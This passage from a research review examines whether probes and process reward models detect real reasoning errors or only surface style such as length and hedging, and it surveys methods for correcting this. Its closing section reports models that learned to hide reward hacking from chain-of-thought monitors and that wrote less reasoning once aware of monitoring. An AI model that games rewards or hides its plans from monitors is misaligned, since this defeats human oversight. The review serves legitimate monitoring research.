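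The fourth row of the table adds the reported gains to the text baseline's scores. Combining the baseline with the probe improves on the probe alone by at most 0.005, so the probe's score already contains nearly all the useful information in the eleven features. This would happen if the probe relied on such features and a little more. It would also happen if the probe checked the reasoning and bad reasoning made traces long and full of backtracking.

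The last row comes from residualisation, this time applied to the probe's score instead of the hidden states. The regression removed the effects of five variables: trace length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. This reduced the probe's advantage over guessing by a little over a quarter. The method is more informative here than in Sahoo and colleagues' study because none of the five variables is equivalent to correctness. But a trace may be long because the model's reasoning went wrong, and in that case removing length also removes evidence of a real failure. The regression was also linear, so it could have missed more complicated effects of the same variables.

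The probe may also be better than it appeared in these tests. Because of a padding error in the software, it often received hidden states from up to 512 tokens too early in the text. For about half of the traces, the state recorded for the last step came from an earlier step. The researchers disclose the error but didn't rerun the experiment with corrected positions.

### Finding the step where a trace fails

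A probe that follows a model's reasoning might show where the reasoning went wrong. To test this, Subhnil and colleagues had the models continue each of their wrong traces several times from regularly spaced points. They defined the failing step as the first one from which the success rate stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the trace. Some wrong traces have no such step, because the problem was too hard for the model from the start or the model could still have reached the right answer at the end.

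The competing method was a rule that used only the length of the trace. For a trace with L steps, it predicts the step

t = round(f × (L − 1)),

where f is a single number fitted to other traces. Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model. With f = 0.75, the rule picks step 15 of a 21-step trace, and the guess counts as correct if the failing step is anywhere from 13 to 17.

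On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, this rule was correct 46.9% of the time. A probe trained specifically to find the failing step averaged 46.3% and did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. On the 8B model, a different probe scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

The hidden states may still contain some information about the failing step. Averaging five of the 4B probes scored 2.6 points above the rule, but the 1.7-point gain from a second set of five, trained with different weights, was unclear. The labels are also noisy, since each success rate came from 4 to 16 continuations, and the padding error affected this test too. Even so, anyone using such a probe to point reviewers to a mistake should first check that it does better than always pointing three-quarters of the way through the text.

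The correctness probe also missed some kinds of failure more often than others. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepted 81% of the wrong 8B traces that had a failing step partway through, but only 47% of those that the model could still have rescued, possibly because the first kind reads more like a finished solution. Calculating the same rates for the text baseline would have been a simple way to test this, but the researchers didn't do so.

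### What four tokens can predict

A probe can also predict correctness before the trace is long enough to show much style. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B after its first few reasoning tokens. After four tokens, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the eventual answer would be right. The best baseline, which used the model's uncertainty about the next token and the length of the text so far, reached 0.59.

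This baseline is weak. At a fixed cut of eight tokens, every trace has the same length so far, so length can't help. More importantly, the baseline had no information about the question. Half of the 1,500 problems came from easy levels, where the model was right 85.1% of the time, and half from hard levels, where it was right 32.1% of the time. So 73% of the right answers were to easy problems and 82% of the wrong ones were to hard problems. A classifier that only used the label "easy" or "hard" would reach an AUROC of

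(0.73 + 0.82) / 2 ≈ 0.77.

Most of the probe's apparent advantage over the baseline could therefore come from recognising hard problems. David also reports results within each group, 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so the probe detected more than whether a problem was easy or hard. But problems within a group still differ in difficulty, and the hidden state after four tokens contains a lot of information about the question.

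The labels are also a problem because the model had to finish within 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 traces reached that limit. Many of these had probably not arrived at an answer. If most of them counted as wrong, they make up the bulk of the roughly 620 wrong answers, and the probe was partly predicting which problems need a long solution. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much a token limit can affect measured accuracy. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of a model's answers to grade-school problems counted as correct, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the software could read were correct.

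### Two answers to the same question

That study, by Jan Kirin, also deals with difficulty better. It uses a looped model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model had to classify a statement as true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The probe received the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of each trace, and the test excluded traces in which the model had already given an answer by then.

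On the first set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the model's probabilities for its own tokens. For a second set of 1,164 questions, Kirin added six facts about the question to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The probe then had almost no lead, scoring 0.683 to the baseline's 0.681. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the margin of error for that gain just included zero.

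Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question. To see why this is a stronger test, suppose the model gets nine out of ten answers right on an easy question and one out of ten right on a hard one. A probe that only detects which question is being answered gives all ten easy answers the same high score and all ten hard ones the same low score. Comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives the probe an AUROC of 0.90. But if each right answer is compared only with wrong answers to the same question, every comparison is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

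Pairing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for everything about the question, including aspects of difficulty that nobody has thought to measure. Residualisation removes only the effects of listed variables, and usually only the linear effects. Both traces in a pair also come from the same model, so the probe can't succeed by telling a stronger model from a weaker one. However, pairing works only for questions that the model has answered both correctly and incorrectly, which excludes the easiest and hardest questions and can make the sample small.

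In the held-out data, 43 questions gave 73 such pairs, each with a right and a wrong attempt at the same question. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of pairs (95% interval, 64% to 83%). The baseline did so in 52%, which is unsurprising because facts about the question are the same for both attempts. So the probe was using something about the particular attempt.

The signal the probe detected was also in the text. Given the same 48 tokens, a classifier using word frequencies ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned language model called DeBERTa ranked 72% correctly. A text baseline is still necessary when traces are paired by question, because the two traces can differ in style. On the first set of questions, the probe did beat both fine-tuned language models, in a comparison that Kirin describes as exploratory.

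A later check suggests that the probe and the text classifiers may both have responded to how early a trace stated its answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs from the second set, the wrong trace stated its answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. It may have been detecting that the model answered too quickly, which is a sensible warning sign but doesn't involve checking the logic. On the grade-school problems, wrong traces didn't tend to finish sooner, and the probe ranked only 53% of pairs correctly. That result fits the same explanation, though its interval runs from 45% to 61%.

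Text baselines can be unreliable too. On the first set, DeBERTa's AUROC across questions fell from 0.770 to 0.523 when Kirin treated the first answer stated in each trace, rather than the last, as the final answer. The probe's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.758 to 0.777. A single poor result from a text classifier may therefore mean that its training went badly, not that the text lacks useful information.

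### Tasks that word counts can't solve

The clearest evidence that hidden states can carry more than surface features comes from a task with no written reasoning. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered yes for all 1,200 conclusions, although half had a single change that made them invalid.

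A linear probe on the model's hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument absent from the probe's training data. A baseline that measured word overlap between the premises and the conclusion reached 0.759. Some false conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the true ones. One, for example, swapped an application and a module in a statement about which had been built and which had been tested. Word counts don't help to identify these false conclusions, but the probe reached 0.897 on 73 conclusions of this kind.

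The signal also took several layers to develop, staying between 0.50 and 0.60 up to layer 4 and levelling off at about 0.95 by layer 16. By contrast, regressions on a PRM's layers in Dontsov and colleagues' study could predict scores for reasoning traces from the second layer onwards.

Much of this information was available without a probe. The model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but the difference was larger for valid conclusions, and that difference alone gave an AUROC of 0.887. When Villuri and colleagues tested the more common set-up, where a model writes its own answer, ten features of the answer's text matched or beat the probes. So a probe can detect logical validity when the experiment removes the easier cues, but it may rely on those cues when they are present.

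Another approach is to collect examples in which the surface cues are misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict what kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 deliberately misleading requests, the probes predicted the tested property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text classifiers. These probes don't predict correctness, but the same kind of test would work for reasoning traces, using untidy correct ones and polished wrong ones.

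The size of a probe's advantage also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used probes on a model's hidden state, taken just before it began to answer, to predict whether its short factual answers would be right. The paper compared the probes with the best of four baselines that used only information about the question. For Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own questions, the probes' gain over that baseline was 3 percentage points or less, within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B on two public trivia sets, the gain was 21 to 25 points, two to six times Qwen's gains on the same sets.

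The comparison slightly favours the probes, since each one's score is the best from 29 layers, but that can't explain a gain of over 20 points. The Llama probe also kept about 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when Kazei moved it between datasets without retraining. A probe that had learned the quirks of one set of questions would probably have lost much more. The experiment included no reasoning traces, so it shows only that some models' hidden states contain information about whether their answers are correct that isn't obvious from the question.

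### Hedging as a sign of error

A text baseline that matches a probe isn't necessarily using a shortcut, because some surface features, such as hedging, can be real evidence of error. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted hedges such as "maybe" and checks such as "let me verify" in the traces of seven models. They combined the counts into a ratio,

hedges / (checks + 1),

so a trace with six hedges and two checks scores 2. Higher ratios predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.75, without using hidden states or any training on correct answers.

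Traces without a single hedge were right 96.1% of the time. The paper's other figures imply an accuracy of about 80% overall and about 75% for traces with at least one hedge. Models also differ in how much they hedge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges in 53% of its traces, compared with 4% for Qwen3 4B, though the Claude traces were summaries of its reasoning. Pandey and colleagues calculated each AUROC within one model and one dataset, so differences between models can't explain the AUROC of 0.75. Differences in question difficulty might explain it, since a model could hedge more on hard questions whether or not it gets them right.

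Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label several kinds of behaviour in traces from 15 models. Among the language-only models, traces that expressed uncertainty were right 13.9 percentage points less often than those that didn't. The researchers then sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems and compared traces of the same problem. For a thinking model, traces that expressed uncertainty were right about as often as the others (+0.6 points). For the version without thinking, they were right 9.4 points less often.

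In the same comparison, thinking traces in which the model corrected itself were right 26.7 points more often than those in which it didn't. A baseline that treated "maybe" and "I made a mistake, so" as the same kind of doubt would therefore combine a neutral sign with a good one. The strongest sign in the study was well-calibrated confidence, but this is hard to interpret because GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it judged whether the model's confidence was justified. Of the traces it approved, 99.6% were right.

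A yes-or-no label may also be too crude for thinking models, which express some doubt in up to 85% of their traces. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, measured the density of hedges, controlling for the problem, the model and trace length. On a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so this compares different models on the same puzzle. Wang also counted "wait" and "actually" as hedges, although those words can introduce a correction.

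Hedging is less useful for predicting errors in final answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, with an AUROC of only 0.56. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), tentative words such as "might" and phrases such as "I think" and "I realize" were more common in wrong explanations.

The words also don't reliably show what the model is doing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) locates the point in each trace after which the model no longer changes its answer. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers of doubt both before and after that point, so a trace can still sound undecided after the answer has stopped changing.

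The useful cue also varies by task. On a set of problems about relations, Wang found that wrong traces were marked by repetition instead of hedging. Their share of repeated five-word phrases was 7.4 points higher than in right traces, though each model made only five to eight errors. A text classifier or probe that learned to rely on hedges in the visual puzzles might miss these errors.

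## Methods for separating style from substance

The usefulness of cues such as hedging and repetition varies by task and model, so nobody can list in advance every cue a detector should ignore. Some methods therefore target one known style feature, usually length. Others try to make a detector depend more on substance without targeting any particular style feature.

### Subtracting the effect of length

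In *CoLD*, Zheng and colleagues correct a PRM's step scores for length. A length penalty subtracts a small amount for each token. A bias estimator, a separate 0.5B language model, learns to predict how much a step's length contributes to its score. Joint training then adjusts both models, pushing the PRM's scores towards zero correlation with length and the estimator's output towards a strong correlation with it. Training still uses the usual correctness labels, so the PRM can't meet the training objective by ignoring the reasoning.

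To stop the estimator from learning substance, the researchers scramble its input. They randomly shift each token's number in the model's vocabulary by up to five places. Neighbouring numbers mostly belong to unrelated words, so the input becomes gibberish of the same length.

The corrected score of a step is

r* = rB − cB − αℓ,

where r is the PRM's score, B is the estimator's output (between 0 and 1), ℓ is the length in tokens, and c and α are constants, usually 1.1 and 0.0001. Rearranging gives

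r* = −(c − r)B − αℓ.

Since r is below 1 and c is 1.1, a larger B always lowers the corrected score. In this invented example, the uncorrected PRM prefers the long version of a correct step to the short one:

| Step | r | B | ℓ | r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 0.80 | 0.50 | 40 | −0.154 |
| Correct, long | 0.88 | 0.70 | 100 | −0.164 |
| Wrong, short | 0.30 | 0.50 | 40 | −0.404 |

The correction reverses that order and still puts the wrong step last, but the result depends on c. With c = 0.7, the correct steps would score 0.046 and 0.116, so the correction would favour the long version. Zheng and colleagues found that 0.7 worked best for one of their three solvers (the models that write the solutions), so removing a preference for length can't fully explain the correction's gains.

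The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of choosing the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. GSM-Plus is a harder variant of GSM8K.

| Version | MATH500 | GSM-Plus | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44.8 | 71.0 | 440 |
| Length penalty alone | 44.8 | 71.5 | 398 |
| Penalty and estimator | 48.0 | 72.1 | 315 |
| Penalty, estimator and joint training | 49.2 | 73.8 | 258 |

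Eight of the 16 candidates were lengthened copies of the other eight. Each copy ends in the same answer as its original, so preferring the original shortens the output without making it more accurate. The rise in accuracy is therefore better evidence than the fall in length. With the other two solvers, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.9 points. In a later test on MATH500 with stronger solvers, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

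(A second table in the paper lists 43.2% on MATH500 for the penalty alone, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that a simple penalty can do harm. The average in the same row only fits 44.8%, so the penalty probably made no difference.)

Some evidence also comes from solutions that nobody had lengthened. On *ProcessBench*, the CoLD PRM reached an average F1 of 60.9, compared with 56.5 for a PRM that Qwen trained on the same human labels. But the comparison doesn't include Zheng and colleagues' own PRM without the correction, so the difference could come from how the two teams trained their models.

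Adding the estimator and penalty to an existing PRM takes less compute than joint training but is less reliable. With EurusPRM, for example, accuracy on MATH500 rose by 1.6 points when Llama generated the solutions and fell by 1.2 points when MetaMath-Mistral-7B generated them.

CoLD seems to correct for length and little else. Zheng and colleagues hope that the estimator also captures wordy phrasing, but that seems unlikely because the scrambling destroys the phrasing. In their own checks, two sentences of equal length with unrelated meanings produced almost identical attention patterns.

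### Flagging scores that rise after an edit

Shihab and colleagues tested three simple defences against padding and reordering, using only Math-Shepherd. The defences flag suspicious traces instead of correcting their scores. Let S be the PRM's score for the original trace and S′ its score for the edited one.

- The ensemble takes the lower of S′ and a Llama judge's verdict, which is 0 or 1. It flags the trace if the result is more than 1.1 × S.
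- Length normalisation subtracts 0.02 per step from both scores and flags the trace if the new score is more than 10% higher.
- Conformal abstention uses scores from 1,000 honest traces. It flags the edited trace if −S′ is above the 95th percentile of their negated scores.

| Defence | Padded traces caught | Reordered traces caught | Honest traces flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 19% | 34% | 5–6% | 0.72 |
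| Length normalisation | 13% | 22% | 4–5% | 0.63 |
| Conformal abstention | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.53 |

A rule that flagged any rise of more than 10% would do about as well as the ensemble. Math-Shepherd's score rose by that much for 22.4% of the padded traces and 32.8% of the reordered ones. Adding the judge can only remove flags, because a verdict of 0 makes the lower value 0. A wrong trace with an inflated score therefore goes unflagged if the judge correctly rejects it. Taking the lower value makes more sense for scoring traces, since the rejected trace would then score 0.

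Length normalisation is also counterproductive because it penalises a padded trace more than its original, which makes a 10% rise less likely.

Conformal abstention checks the wrong end of the score range. Successful padding raises a score, but the method abstains only when −S′ is above the 95th percentile, which means that S′ is among the lowest 5% of honest scores. Shihab and colleagues say that the edits didn't push scores into the upper tail of the honest range, but by their formula, the method would have missed the edits even if they had.

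The ensemble and length normalisation also need the original trace's score, which a user who receives only a padded trace won't have. It isn't clear how these methods flagged honest traces either, since a trace with a positive score can't score 10% more than itself. If their false-positive rates are right, both methods would flag many honest traces. For example, if 100 of 10,000 traces were padded, the ensemble would catch 19 of them and flag about 495 honest ones, so fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

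### Averaging out suspect features

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) edit the hidden states of a process reward model. They train sparse autoencoders to split these states into features and look for features that accompany undeservedly high scores. They then calculate the average score a step would get across those features' usual range of values.

Their reasoning is that annotators tend to favour certain phrasing, so a style feature Z influences both the text X and its label Y. Statisticians call Z a confounder. One standard remedy, backdoor adjustment, considers each value that Z can take and weights it by how common it is:

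adjusted score of x = Σ_z (score of x with Z set to z) × P(Z = z).

Suppose a feature responds to confident conclusions. It is off in 70% of all steps, weak in 20% and strong in 10%. For one step, the PRM returns 0.4 with the feature off, 0.6 with it weak and 0.9 with it strong. The adjusted score is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.49. The step gets this score whether or not its wording sounds confident, as long as the wording affects nothing else in the hidden state.

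The causal argument doesn't quite apply, because a style feature is part of the text. The same text can't occur both with and without the feature, so no data set can show how the feature affects that text's label. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by editing the hidden state, which makes the PRM's output independent of the chosen features. This could be useful even if the causal argument is wrong.

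The choice of features is a bigger problem. Song and colleagues put wrong steps with high scores in one group and all other steps in the other, then select features whose average activation differs clearly between the two. Because the second group contains all the correct steps, this comparison can also select a feature that signals a real mistake. Averaging out that feature would make the PRM worse at finding the mistake. Comparing high-scoring wrong steps with low-scoring wrong steps would better identify what misleads the PRM, since every step in both groups would be wrong.

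The labels may also be unreliable. The appendix presents two more high-scoring solutions as flawed, but both are correct as printed. One finds a coefficient of −256 for a cubic equation. According to the accompanying text, it is missing a minus sign, but the printed solution has the sign and reaches the right answer.

The features are also hard to interpret. In the one layer whose training the paper shows, about 3,600 features were active at once, nearly as many as the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state. Dontsov and colleagues allowed only 60. With so many active, a single feature is less likely to represent one recognisable habit of style.

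The method still improved accuracy in every test. Across two PRMs and three solvers, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. The edits lowered the scores of high-scoring wrong steps by about 0.04 on average, while editing randomly chosen features changed almost nothing. So the selected features affect the scores, whether or not they represent style. Llama-3.2-3B gained about as much as the other two solvers, although its solutions weren't in the autoencoders' training data.

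### Training against a writer of convincing errors

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, don't try to identify any shortcut. Their method, APRM, trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B against each other. A generator rewrites correct steps from the MATH training set so that they contain errors, and the PRM judges the results. An automatic check decides whether each new step is really wrong, and both models receive a reward:

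| Generated step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Accepts | −1 | +1 |
| Right | Rejects | −1 | −1 |

The generator and the PRM take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the reasoning steps used to train the PRM are original correct steps. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM keeps detecting older kinds of error.

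In principle, training a PRM against a generator that is rewarded for errors the PRM accepts could remove a style shortcut that nobody has noticed. If the PRM accepts any polished step, the generator can earn rewards by writing polished errors until the PRM stops accepting them. In a problem about dice, the generator's errors became subtler during training. At first it miscounted the odd faces, and by the end it took a simple average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one.

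The rewards address only one of the two failures, however. The generator gets no reward for a correct step that the PRM wrongly rejects, so training does not encourage it to produce sound reasoning in an unusual style. The PRM's reliable examples of correct steps all come from the MATH solutions, so it could learn to give lower scores to other styles of writing.

The automatic check in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* could make a process reward model (PRM) more sensitive to style by teaching it to penalise rewording. The paper's ICML 2026 summary describes the check as a fast set of mathematical checks, but according to the full paper, it measures a step's similarity to a reference solution, including its nouns, numbers and order of operations. A correct step in different words might fail, and the PRM would then lose a point for accepting it.

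Juneja and colleagues report that APRM improves on the best earlier PRM method, ReST-MCTS, by an average of 3.4 points across five benchmarks and four solvers, but the individual scores in their table imply 2.3 points, with no gain on MATH500. One of the printed averages must be wrong, because with Gemma-3-27B the two methods' averages differ by 12.6 points even though APRM is at most 6.4 points ahead on any single benchmark.

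Some of the improvement carries over to other subjects. On a set of university science questions, APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points with all four solvers. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% accuracy on MATH500 when trained with rewards from APRM, compared with 83.0% with rewards from ReST-MCTS and 80.0% with rewards from checking final answers.

APRM still accepted some solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, the solver applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator has difficulty producing this kind of error. If so, the PRM learns to catch only the errors the generator can produce, and the same limit would apply to polished styles.

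### Pairs that hold style or reasoning fixed

Matched pairs make it possible to choose what a detector learns from each comparison. Suppose that a PRM's score is the sum of a substance part u and a style part s. Three kinds of pair then give these differences in score:

| Pair | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong reasoning, same style | u(right) − u(wrong) |
| Polished and plain versions of the same reasoning | s(polished) − s(plain) |
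| Right but plain, wrong but polished | [u(right) − u(wrong)] − [s(polished) − s(plain)] |

Training on same-style pairs makes the first difference larger, so the PRM gets better at finding errors, but it doesn't reduce an existing preference for polish, because that preference cancels out when both traces have the same style. Training on different styles of the same reasoning can shrink the preference, but a PRM that gave every trace the same score would also meet that goal. The mixed pairs in the last row train both parts at once. Real scores aren't simple sums, but the example shows why one kind of pair may not be enough.

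The pairs that matter most depend on the PRM. Tiwari and colleagues found that rewording barely changed the scores of two PRMs, but both missed some corruptions, so same-style pairs would probably help those two more. Dealing with padding would require training on padded and unpadded versions of the same reasoning.

PRISM, the method that Agrawal and colleagues use to reduce a PRM's leaning towards "correct", is close to training on same-style pairs. Each pair consists of a right and a wrong next step after the same partial solution. If their scores are r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

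−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A PRM that can't tell the steps apart has a loss of 0.69, and a perfect separation of 1 and 0 brings it down to 0.31.

The usual objective trains each score separately. In an example from the paper, a correct step scores 0.85 and a wrong one that shares most of its reasoning scores 0.80. The usual objective pushes the wrong step's score hard towards 0, although the ranking is already right, and this can also lower the scores of correct steps that look similar. The pairwise loss only widens the gap between the two scores.

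Agrawal and colleagues got about 26,000 pairs from human labels alone. They raised the total to about 220,000 by adding later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations. PRISM lowered the share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench by 22 points, and the human-labelled pairs account for about 8 of those points.

On the natural errors in *ProcessBench*, the trade-off was worse. Across the four subsets, PRISM found the first error in 2 to 6 percentage points more of the flawed solutions but accepted 3 to 13 points fewer of the sound ones. F1 fell slightly on three subsets. (These figures assume that the table's column labels are swapped, because the printed labels contradict the paper's description.) One possible reason is that many of the wrong steps in training were only premature, and a PRM can learn that a final answer shouldn't appear early without getting better at checking algebra.

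PRISM also leaves out some of the pairs that would be most useful against style shortcuts. Agrawal and colleagues discard every pair in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, because such pairs make training unstable. The discarded pairs include any in which the PRM prefers a polished error to a plain correct step. The smallest score gap in the groups they used for training was 0.1. This filter probably explains why only 132,000 of the 220,000 pairs remained, and only 12,000 of the 26,000 based on human labels.

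A 1.5B model trained with PRISM as the reward reached 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% under the original Qwen PRM. The paper doesn't give the model's accuracy before training, so training with either PRM could have lowered it.

### Rewriting traces before scoring them

Another option is to leave the detector unchanged and have a language model rewrite every trace in the same plain style before scoring. This assumes that the rewrite keeps every claim, including the false ones. But language models tend to correct mistakes as they rewrite, so a flawed trace can receive a good score.

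Even with a careful prompt, rewriting can change the meaning of some sentences. To make the lengthened copies in *CoLD*, Zheng and colleagues told DeepSeek to keep all mistakes and not to add or split steps. In a manual check of 300 rewritten sentences, 95.3% kept their meaning. If each sentence has an independent 4.7% chance of changing its meaning, 38% of ten-sentence solutions will contain at least one change.

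Rewriting also removes only part of a model's signature. Modarres and colleagues could usually still tell which model had written a response after it was paraphrased, so a detector that had learned to score certain models higher could still recognize them by what they tend to say.

Rewriting text in neutral wording can remove the evidence a monitor needs, which probably explains why Yan and colleagues' monitor did much worse on sycophancy after rewriting. To prevent this, whoever writes the rewriting instructions would have to specify which words to keep, such as hedges and references to other people's opinions, and would again have to decide in advance what counts as style.

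Rewriting the detector's training data in the same way would probably help, since the detector would then be trained on the kind of neutral text it has to score. Keeping the original trace would also let a reviewer compare its score with that of the rewritten version. A large gap would be a reason to look at the trace, though it wouldn't show whether style or a bad rewrite caused the gap.

### What it costs to ignore style

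Ignoring style lowers accuracy whenever style is informative. For length, the cost follows from a simple formula. If length has a correlation of k with correctness, a score that is uncorrelated with length can have a correlation with correctness of at most

√(1 − k²).

This limit is 0.95 for k = 0.3 and 0.80 for k = 0.6. The joint training in *CoLD* pushes a PRM towards this constraint, so such training is safest where length is only weakly related to correctness.

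The loss may still be worth accepting. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 traces, following polish alone is right 85% of the time. Suppose a second detector checks only the reasoning and correctly classifies 80% of the right traces and 80% of the wrong ones, whatever their style. Combining the two doesn't beat 85%, because polish is the stronger clue and the best rule follows it whenever the two disagree. If someone polishes all the traces, that rule accepts every one and its accuracy drops to 50%, while the second detector stays at 80%.

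The second detector is therefore 5 points less accurate if nothing changes and 30 points more accurate if everything gets polished. Its expected accuracy is higher if the chance of that polishing is more than 1 in 7. For a fixed set of traces from known models, the chance may well be lower. When training rewards the detector's score, the chance is probably much higher.

Too strong a correction can reduce accuracy more than the shortcut did. When Zheng and colleagues raised the length penalty α from 0.0001 to 0.1, a 100-token step lost 10 points. PRM scores only range from 0 to 1, so length then determined almost the entire score. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, average accuracy on the two benchmarks fell from 61.5% to 53.7%, below the 57.9% without any correction. With MuggleMath-13B, the weakest of the three solvers without a correction, it fell from 45.9% to 32.6%. Zheng and colleagues note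 that very short steps often leave out necessary reasoning.

Correcting for one stylistic feature doesn't correct for the others. A process reward model that has stopped favouring long steps may still favour confident conclusions or familiar notation, and a model trained against it can exploit those preferences instead. Adversarial training and matched pairs don't require a list of features, but they can only cover styles that the generator or editor produces.

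The main experiments for these methods mostly vary the solver or the subject, which changes style and substance together. A more direct test would leave one kind of style edit out of training. For example, a PRM could train on pairs that vary in padding and polish, then score sound solutions with reordered steps or clumsy grammar. If its scores stayed steady on those and still fell when the reasoning was wrong, it would have learned something more general than which styles to ignore.

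## What follows when the monitored model can vary its style

A detector's test results apply to the kind of writing in the test, and the model it monitors may later write differently. The developer may replace or retrain the model, someone may instruct it to change its style, or training may reward it for getting a high score from the detector.

### Three causes of a change in style

A new model can write differently from earlier ones even when no one intends to affect the detector. This happened with the Qwen PRM when reasoning models began to produce long traces full of rechecks. A more recent case is GPT-6 Astra, whose safety documentation OpenAI published in September 2026. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra produces "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". Shortening a trace is mostly a change in style, but leaving out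 evidence changes its substance, so shortened copies of an older model's traces would be a poor substitute for Astra's own traces in a test.

Instructions can have a similar effect. For example, a user may ask for brief reasoning, or a developer's prompt may set a format. Information about the setting can also matter. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they had information that they were being monitored.

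When the detector's score is the reward, training favours whatever writing scores well. This is how a small model earned a perfect PRM score with one empty sentence. The same problem arises with monitors. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen model on mathematics problems where any negative answer earned full marks, and also rewarded it for satisfying a monitor. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still exploiting the grading flaw.

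Google measured a milder version in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. While the training put pressure on the model's reasoning, signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26% and hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

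These figures suggest that both style and substance changed. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% rise. About 89 of them would have appeared in the reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only 10%. If the hacking terms came mostly from those mentions, the average mention contained about half as many terms by the end. A monitor that relied on the vocabulary would have lost more of its ability to detect hacks than one that tracked the plan, though both would have missed the hacks that didn't appear in the reasoning.

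Ordinary retraining and pressure from a detector can be hard to tell apart. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways training might make traces less useful. One is that the same model writes the trace and the graded output, so rewarding only the output can still change the trace. Developers may also have reasons to reward the trace directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that process supervision, the kind of training PRMs make possible, could improve safety but might require training on the trace, which would change the text the monitor depends on.

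### How well models control their written reasoning

In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) tested whether reasoning models follow instructions about the form of their traces. They put eight kinds of instruction before ordinary exam-style questions and scored compliance from 0 to 1.

| Group | Instructions | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Write in capitals, in Spanish, or with digits in place of letters | None |
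| Addition | Number each sentence, or begin or end each one with a set marker | None |
| Suppression | Leave out a given word, or avoid the first person | Usually small |

With the instruction alone, average compliance was 50% for GLM-5.2, 8% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. Qwen and OLMo scored low partly because they began nearly every trace with "Okay", which already breaks an instruction to write in capitals. When the researchers intervened on the opening and supplied an example, compliance rose to 49% for Qwen and 37% for OLMo. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model can't write differently. Van Deventer and colleagues also point out that a model can add misleading information later in a trace without an unusual opening, so these tests may understate the kind of control that matters.

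The researchers then compared twelve models. Those that did well on one style or addition task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. Scores on the two suppression tasks were also correlated (0.74). But the average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so a single score for "control" would combine abilities that don't increase together.

In one test, a monitor had to identify the physics theorems a model had used. Models that were better at the style and addition tasks tended to be easier to monitor (correlations of 0.29 to 0.74), while those better at leaving out a word tended to be harder to monitor (−0.55). These results are only suggestive, because with twelve models a single correlation needs to be about 0.59 in either direction to reach the usual 5% significance level, and the study calculated 48 of them. Most models also scored near the maximum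 on the physics test, so their ranking depends on small differences.

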